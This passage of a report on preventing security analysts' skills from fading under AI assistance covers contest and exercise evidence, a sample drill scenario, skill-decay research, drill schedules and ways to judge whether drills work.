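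By that method, the advantage shrank from 3.2 times among all teams to 1.69 times among the top 5%. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI-assisted team solved 32. This doesn't prove that the best human-only teams are better than the best AI-assisted teams, because there were eight times as many human-only teams, which made an exceptional one more likely. The top 5% of AI-assisted teams was also only six teams.

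AI also sped up strong teams more than weak ones. The top AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast as the top human-only teams, compared with 1.4 times as fast across all teams that solved a challenge. IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-ranked teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Tang and colleagues saw the same thing when people with little security knowledge tried hard puzzles.

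Hack The Box calls this a "controlled comparison", but it doesn't describe assigning teams to AI at random or explain how it kept human-only teams from using chatbots. Teams that brought a working AI agent may already have been more skilled. The company also warns that AI gives beginners a "productivity illusion", in which they solve more challenges without becoming more skilled. This is plausible and fits the experiments on learners, but the contest counted solved challenges and didn't test what beginners could do without AI.

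### A scenario in which the AI helps, misleads and disappears

The dental software company asks its outside testing firm to prepare a functional exercise lasting just over three hours. The analysts work on a copy of the company's systems with their usual AI tool, while the contractor handles real alerts.

In the story, an intruder guesses the password to one clinic's account and uses a flaw to take control of the web server. At 9:40 the intruder copies patient files to an outside address, then adds false lines to the server's log so that the transfer looks like a backup. Tampering with the log is realistic, since attackers in the NATO exercise Locked Shields also do it, according to Nextron Systems (2026), a company that supports teams there. The intruder can't change the firewall's log or the backup program's own records, because both are on other machines.

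| Time | What happens | State of the AI | What the data collector records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The organiser explains the rules. The newer analyst works with the AI, and the senior checks the original logs | On | Whether both know who may overrule it |
| 9:10 | Sixty alerts arrive | Useful: it correctly links 55 of them to password guessing and names the clinic's account | How soon they confirm this and block the account |
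| 9:35 | Each analyst spends ten minutes writing down what the intruder may do next | Paused | Each person's own ideas |
| 9:45 | Alert: the web server has sent out a large amount of data | Misled: it cites the false lines, calls the transfer a backup and recommends closing the alert | Whether anyone checks the firewall or the backup records first |
| 10:10 | Inject, only if they closed the alert: the backup supplier phones to ask why no backup has arrived since Sunday | Still misled | Whether they reopen the alert, and what else they now doubt |
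| 10:25 | Inject: someone has logged in to the AI tool's account from an unknown address | On, but no longer safe to use | Who decides to switch it off, and how quickly |
| 10:35 | The organiser switches off the AI if nobody has. Each analyst works alone for 20 minutes | Unavailable | Which facts each person can support from the logs |
| 10:55 | The analysts work together, with the newer one leading | Unavailable | Whether they find the flaw and the stolen files |
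| 11:20 | Inject: a clinic asks whether it can keep using the booking system. They have ten minutes to decide | Unavailable | Their reasons for taking the server offline or leaving it on |
| 11:40 | They write a handover for an engineer who has seen none of this | Unavailable | Whether the engineer can tell fact from guess |
| 11:50 | Review, until 12:20 | Off | What to change, and who will do it |

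The organiser should score the first stage as carefully as the second. An analyst who distrusts everything the AI produces will catch the false backup but may also spend the morning sorting sixty alerts by hand. A skilled analyst checks both answers quickly, accepts the first and rejects the second.

The AI may detect the false lines, so the testing firm should run the case through it several times beforehand. If the AI does detect them, the organiser can replay a stored wrong answer instead, as with any planted error, and reveal this in the review. Stored answers also let the organiser give two groups the same exercise, since an AI tool may respond differently each time.

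The analysts must be able to reach the true evidence. If the firewall's log were false too, they would have no fair way to find out the truth, and would learn only that they can't trust anything.

Suppose the analysts accept the backup story and reopen the alert only after the supplier's call. Each then works alone, and the senior analyst supports five facts from the logs while the newer one supports two. The report should record that the team found the theft by 11:20 but needed a hint, and that the newer analyst couldn't yet have managed alone. The company might then add to its procedure that analysts must check the firewall before closing an alert about outgoing data.

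The company could also run the scenario as a two-hour tabletop exercise. That would still test the decisions at 10:25 and 11:20, but not whether anyone can read a firewall log.

### What large exercises have tested

Governments now run much bigger exercises that include AI, but their published accounts contain little about human skill. Locked Shields is a functional exercise in which teams defend a simulated country against live attackers. In April 2026 it had 16 teams, more than 4,000 participants from 41 nations and about 8,000 attacks, according to its organiser, a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia (CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026)). The centre mentions AI "across key components of the exercise" but does not list those components. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise*, quotes a representative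 who called language models a "massive force multiplier" for both attack and defence. The centre gives no figures to support this impression.

Pihelgas, who works for the software company Dynatrace, describes what an AI research team tried at the rehearsal in March. The team has been exploring how AI agents could sort alerts, add context and pick out the incidents most likely to interrupt a service. In one experiment, several agents each found the same weakness on different machines at different times because they didn't share their findings. The experiment tested the AI, and Pihelgas doesn't report any comparison of people working with and without it.

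The fullest account is of Defence Cyber Marvel, a five-day British military exercise held in February 2026 with over 2,500 people from 29 countries. Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* describes separate AI assistants for general questions, for the attackers and for the referees. Defenders also had AI that explained alerts and linked them into possible attacks. Referees scored the defending teams on keeping systems available, detecting attacks, reporting them and restoring service.

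Garside's company, Elastic, supplied the security software and turned off its automatic blocking for most of the exercise, because the blocking would have stopped too many of the attacks for the defenders to get much practice. Teams could use the software fully near the end. A SOC could likewise limit its AI while people learn and restore full use later.

Garside counts 2,797 AI conversations, only about one per participant, though some of the AI features didn't involve a conversation. The organisers could trace every AI request to a team, so they could have checked whether teams that used AI more scored higher, but Garside reports no such comparison.

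CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held two tabletop exercises in 2024 on incidents involving AI systems. The first lasted four hours and brought together more than 50 experts, according to CISA. The goals were to improve how companies and the government share information and to find gaps in their response plans (CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*). The second tested a draft playbook for sharing this information. The AI was part of the affected system, so these exercises offer little guidance on working with an AI assistant.

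In April 2026 the US Army held a half-day tabletop exercise with 14 executives from technology companies to speed up the adoption of AI agents for defence (U.S. Army, *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*, 2026). A meeting of this kind is unlikely to measure an analyst's skill.

None of these accounts reports how well people worked after the AI was taken away. Defence Cyber Marvel's organisers could easily test this, because the exercise had about 40 defending teams, each with its own AI connection. They could switch off the AI for a randomly chosen half of the teams on the third day and for the other half on the fourth, then compare how many attacks each half detected.

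## Setting the schedule and judging whether the drills work

A security team needs to run a drill often enough that people remember what they practised, but not so often that it takes time away from patching and restore tests. Psychologists have measured how fast people lose skills they don't use, and their results give a rough starting point for a schedule.

### How fast unused skills fade

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 178 results from studies that trained adults, left them without practice for a while, and tested them again. They expressed each loss as an effect size:

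*d* = (average score after the gap − average score right after training) / standard deviation of the scores.

| Time without practice | Number of results | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | 0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
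| More than a year | 3 | −1.27 |

A *d* of −1.27 means that after more than a year, the average person scored about where the bottom tenth of the group had scored right after training. Arthur and colleagues seem to have misread their own statistic when they say that after a year people performed at less than 92% of their earlier level, which makes the loss sound trivial. The *d* they use there, −1.4, means that about 92% of the original scores would be better than the average person's new one.

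Losses tend to grow with time, but the figures are very uneven. The table shows smaller losses after two months than after five days, probably because each row pools different studies of different tasks.

People lost more skill on mental tasks (−1.15) than on physical ones (−0.75), and they lost more accuracy (−1.00) than speed (−0.32). Investigating an alert is mental work in which accuracy matters most, so the larger loss applies to it in both comparisons. People also lost far more when they were tested in a different setting from the training, but only four results support this.

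Studies disagree on whether skill at fixed procedures, such as restoring a backup from instructions, fades faster than skill at open-ended work. Arthur and colleagues found that skill at open-ended tasks faded faster, but suspected this was because most of the open-ended tasks in their data were mental ones. A later review, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, found that skill at fixed procedures faded faster.

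The largest recent review covers skills with a physical component, including medical procedures, sports and military tasks. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, collected 1,352 effect sizes from 457 sources and fitted a straight line to them. For accuracy, the line is roughly

*d* = −0.25 − 0.08 × (months without practice),

which gives about −0.5 after three months and −1.2 after a year. According to the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lose half of what training gained them after about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

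### Why no exact interval follows for security work

Those 6.5 months should not be treated as a rule for a SOC, because the choice of tasks alone can greatly change the result. When Tatel reran the 1998 analysis using only studies of physical skills from the same era, the average loss in the first week was 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 1.01 in the original. In the newer data, the length of the gap explained only about 14% of the variation in accuracy results and 5% in speed results. Few of the gaps were long enough to be much help, since only 29 of 493 were longer than six months.

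Most analysts also don't stop practising completely. A typical study taught people something new and then kept them away from it, whereas the dental software company's senior analyst investigated intrusions for ten years and still reads alerts every day. An analyst like this may lose skill more slowly than the people in those studies, but the analyst hired last year may have very little skill yet.

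An effect size also compares people's scores with each other, so a manager can't tell from it whether those people can still do the task to the required standard.

Research on spaced practice can help with deciding how to divide up the drill time. Memory experiments show that people usually remember more from several sessions spread over weeks than from one long session of the same total length. This is a good reason to prefer four spaced half-day drills to two consecutive full days. But many of those experiments used facts or word lists, and the best gap between sessions depends on how long people need to remember the material. Arthur and colleagues did not include the spacing of practice in their analysis.

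Each team has to find its own interval between drills, and three months is a reasonable first guess. If analysts meet the standard in two drills in a row, the team can wait four or five months before the next drill of that skill, and if they fall short, it can wait two months. The team should judge analysts by their first case of the day, because people relearn as they go and may do well on the third case even if they had forgotten a good deal.

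### A yearly plan for 12 analysts

Suppose a SOC has 12 analysts who each work 1,700 hours a year, or 20,400 hours in all. A moderate plan might contain:

- **Manual casework.** Each analyst works real cases without AI for one hour a week, 48 weeks a year. This takes 12 × 48 = 576 hours.
- **AI-off drills.** Four half-days of four hours each take 12 × 16 = 192 hours.
- **One mixed exercise.** Two eight-hour days take another 192 hours.

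The total is 960 hours, or 80 hours per analyst, which is 4.7% of their working time. No experiment shows that these are the right amounts. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recommends a similar alternation between AI-assisted and unaided work but did not test it.

The weekly hour keeps the gaps between practice sessions short, but it isn't long enough to trace an intrusion from start to finish, so the team needs the drills as well. As in the baseline test, analysts shouldn't choose their own cases. Once they have written down a verdict, they can compare it with the AI's and investigate any disagreement. The 12 analysts can't all leave the alerts at once, so the team can run each drill twice, with six people each time. The second group needs a different case, because the first group will talk about theirs.

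The 4.7% leaves out preparation. If the organiser spends 20 hours on each drill and 80 on the mixed exercise, the plan takes 1,120 hours, or 5.5%. But only part of the manual casework time is lost, because analysts close real cases while they practise. If a case takes 22 minutes by hand and 9 with AI, as it did for the dental company's senior analyst, an hour of manual work gets as much done as 25 minutes with AI. The 576 hours of manual casework would then reduce the team's output by the equivalent of about 340 hours of work with AI.

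Other teams need a different mix:

| Team | Manual casework | Drills | Mixed exercise | Total hours | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 analysts | 576 | 192 | 192 | 960 | 4.7% |
| 12 analysts, three of them juniors | 1,008 | 192 | 192 | 1,392 | 6.8% |
| Two analysts | 96 | 16 | 8 | 120 | 3.5% |
| 12 analysts, behind on essential work | 288 | 48 | 0 | 336 | 1.6% |

**Juniors** do four hours of manual casework a week in this plan, with help from an experienced colleague, until they can meet the standard alone. A stricter approach is to withhold the AI from them at first. The university SOC in *It is Not Yet Another Tool* gave its AI assistant only to analysts managers considered experienced, and let them decide whether to use it. Nobody tested whether this made the less experienced analysts learn faster, and a company that copies it has to accept slower work from its newest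 staff.

Small teams can keep the weekly hour but reduce the rest. The dental company's two analysts would do two drills a year and the half-day mixed exercise that the testing firm prepared. Their main difficulty is preparation time, since a scenario takes as long to write for two people as for 12.

**Teams behind on essential work** should not let practice delay it further. In the last row, analysts do manual casework every other week and run one drill, which can be a piece of overdue work. If nobody has restored a backup for 14 months, two people can restore one from the printed instructions with the AI switched off, which also gives the company its restore test. The manager should set a date to review the reduced plan, or it will probably become permanent.

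### Telling learning from familiarity

Analysts who do better in their fourth drill than in their first may have learned to investigate, or they may have got used to drills. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who never asked the AI for help nearly doubled their speed at placing objects correctly between the first and last stages of a session that took about an hour. Some objects carried markings that revealed their position, so people could improve by learning those clues. A SOC that buys all its scenarios from one firm may have the same problem if its analysts learn that the scenarios always involve a second account.

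Reusing a scenario with the names and times changed is fine for practice, but to judge progress the team needs a case with a different kind of attack. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026), in *Toss If Perishable*, invited back four students who had worked on a data breach in the Mock SOC, this time for a ransomware scenario. They knew the format but not the incident, which suits such a test, though four people are too few to show much.

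The test should also come at least a month after the last drill, because a test on the same afternoon mostly measures what people can remember for a few hours.

Even a delayed test on new cases can't show that the drills caused an improvement, because the analysts also gained six months of experience and the company may have bought better log software. A staggered start helps separate these effects while still giving everyone the drills. The manager randomly divides the 12 analysts into two groups of six, starts the drills with one group in January and the other in July, and tests everyone without AI in January and again just before the second group starts. If both groups improved equally, the drills probably weren't the reason.

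Twelve analysts are too few for a firm answer, however. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of *d* standard deviations, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*².

With six people per group, the drills would have to improve scores by about 1.6 standard deviations for the effect to be detected, which is more than people lose in a year on Tatel's line. If the drills prevented all of the six-month loss on that line (0.72 standard deviations), detecting the effect would take about 30 people per group, or five SOCs of this size working together. Adjusting for each analyst's January score could roughly halve that number if the January and July scores have a correlation of about 0.7.

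The company should judge the drills by outcomes that would matter in a real attack, mainly how many attacks analysts miss and how long they take to contain the rest. A company may have only two or three serious incidents a year, so most of the data will have to come from staged attacks and planted errors. To measure speed, a team should report how many attacks it contained by a fixed deadline rather than its average containment time, which can get worse as the team improves. Suppose a team contains four of ten staged attacks in an average of two hours, and a year later contains eight of ten in an average of three hours. The average rose only because the team now contains harder attacks as well.

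### What a pass rate alone hides

Suppose the 12 analysts judge ten cases each, half of them real attacks. In spring they miss four of the 60 attacks and raise false alarms on 16 of the 60 harmless cases. In autumn they miss 15 attacks and raise five false alarms. They judge 83% of cases correctly both times, and the same number of analysts may pass, but the share of attacks they miss rises from 7% to 25%.

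Bono reports that in Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts with the AI agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77% overall, but missed attacks far more often when the agent had wrongly called an email harmless. A company that looked only at the overall figure would have no reason to practise catching the AI's errors.

Average scores can also hide differences in how much each group learned. In *EduSOC* (2026), 50 students worked in a simulated SOC with AI responders, and their average knowledge score rose from 6.5 to 7.4 out of 10. Nearly all of the gain came from 19 postgraduate security students, who improved by about two points, while the 11 management students improved by less than a tenth of a point. A SOC could see the same pattern if a drill suits its senior analysts but its juniors can't follow it.

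A pass rate also depends on the difficulty of the exercise. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) suggests revising an exercise if most teams don't score well, because it may not match their ability. This makes sense for teaching, but if the organiser keeps adjusting the difficulty until most people pass, the pass rate will stay high whether or not anyone improves. The team should keep a few cases unchanged and secret for comparison, and never give an analyst the same one twice.

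### Whether cyber exercises improve later performance

There is little direct evidence on whether the drills work. Vykopal and Čeleda (2024) found relatively few published papers on tabletop exercises in their review, *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*. EduSOC had no comparison group, so its students may have improved partly because they had seen what the first test covered.

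In the best experiment, *T1GER*, Glas, Kersten and colleagues (2026) took the exercise that a commercial SOC uses to train new first-line analysts and added feedback on each task, optional hints and a leaderboard. They randomly assigned 144 students to the old or new version. Students using the new version found it more motivating and easier to follow, and those who finished took 65 minutes on average, compared with 73 for the old version. The group using the new version did no better than the other group on a multiple-choice knowledge test straight afterwards.

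The new version of the exercise was more enjoyable, but it may have taught students less. On questions about applying the lessons to other alerts, students who used it averaged 44%, while the others averaged 54%. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from nothing to 20 points. Glas and colleagues describe the knowledge results as equivalent, but a lack of significant differences doesn't prove that. Almost all the students were new to SOC work.

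*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that this trial measures what the redesign added, since the comparison group did the SOC's existing exercise. The trial can't show whether either version is better than no exercise, which a manager needs to know when deciding whether to spend 960 hours.

No published study appears to have tested whether drills prevent or reverse skill loss from AI, in security or any other field. Doctors are discussing the same remedies with equally little evidence. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a 2026 survey of lung specialists in ten countries, found broad support for measures against deskilling but did not measure the specialists' performance.

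*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of a remedy, an experiment on fractions with 704 people, most of whom practised with an AI assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw a message about how much help they had requested and what this meant for their own skill. The message roughly halved their odds of asking for complete answers (odds ratio 0.47) and improved their results on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51).

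Other participants earned ten points for a right answer reached without much help, but only one if they had asked for the complete solution. The researchers found no evidence that this changed anything, so a SOC has little reason to expect much from prizes for avoiding AI. Showing analysts how often they ask for a finished verdict takes almost no effort and is worth trying, although the experiment used fraction problems, which are very different from security investigations. The experiment studied learning during practice, so it doesn't show how to restore a lost skill.

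### Alternatives to drills

**Judging before seeing the AI's answer** builds practice into ordinary work. *First Impressions* (2026) found that AI summaries of product reviews influenced people most when they saw the summary first, and much less when they had already formed a view from the reviews. In the logic-puzzle experiment, people who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests made little difference. As in the Trio study, people chose how to use the AI, so working alone first may not have caused the greater improvement.

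Recording the analyst's first verdict also makes over-reliance measurable. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the relevant cases. An analyst who switches from a right verdict to the AI's wrong one is over-relying on it, and an analyst who keeps a wrong verdict when the AI is right is relying on it too little. Without the first verdict, nobody can tell whether an analyst who agrees with a wrong AI followed it or made the same mistake independently.

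If writing a first verdict takes two extra minutes and an analyst handles ten cases a day, this adds about 70 hours a year, nearly as much as the whole 80-hour plan. Doing it for a random fifth of cases takes about 14 hours. Analysts in a hurry may also write "probably harmless" every time, so someone has to read the verdicts.

**Rotating people through manual work** means having one analyst at a time work without AI. If a case takes nine minutes with AI and 22 without, a team of 12 loses about 1,000 hours of output a year, slightly more than with the 960-hour plan. If each analyst works manually for a month at a time, everyone then goes 11 months without practice. Switching analysts daily loses the same amount of output but gives everyone a turn about every two and a half weeks. Rotation gives more practice on real alerts than drills do, but most of those alerts are harmless, and an analyst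 could rotate for years without investigating a stolen administrator account.

**Apprenticeships** suit people who never learned the skill. A junior works through cases with an experienced analyst, who asks the junior to explain their reasoning and gradually gives less help. *AI as Teammate*, a proposal for medical training, would reserve some tasks for teaching by human experts. It cites a study of 157 first-year medical students in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done on two parts of a simulated patient visit. Juniors who practise alone may therefore not notice their mistakes.

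A senior analyst who spends two hours a week with each of three juniors spends 288 hours a year on this, on top of the time lost to the juniors' slower work. Senior analysts are the people the SOC can least spare, and they may become harder to find. Gartner predicts that by 2028 a third of senior security operations roles will stay vacant for more than a year, partly because AI leaves fewer junior jobs in which to gain experience (Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*). Gartner's analysts recommend regular manual checking in both initial and continuing training, along with incentives for people to stay.
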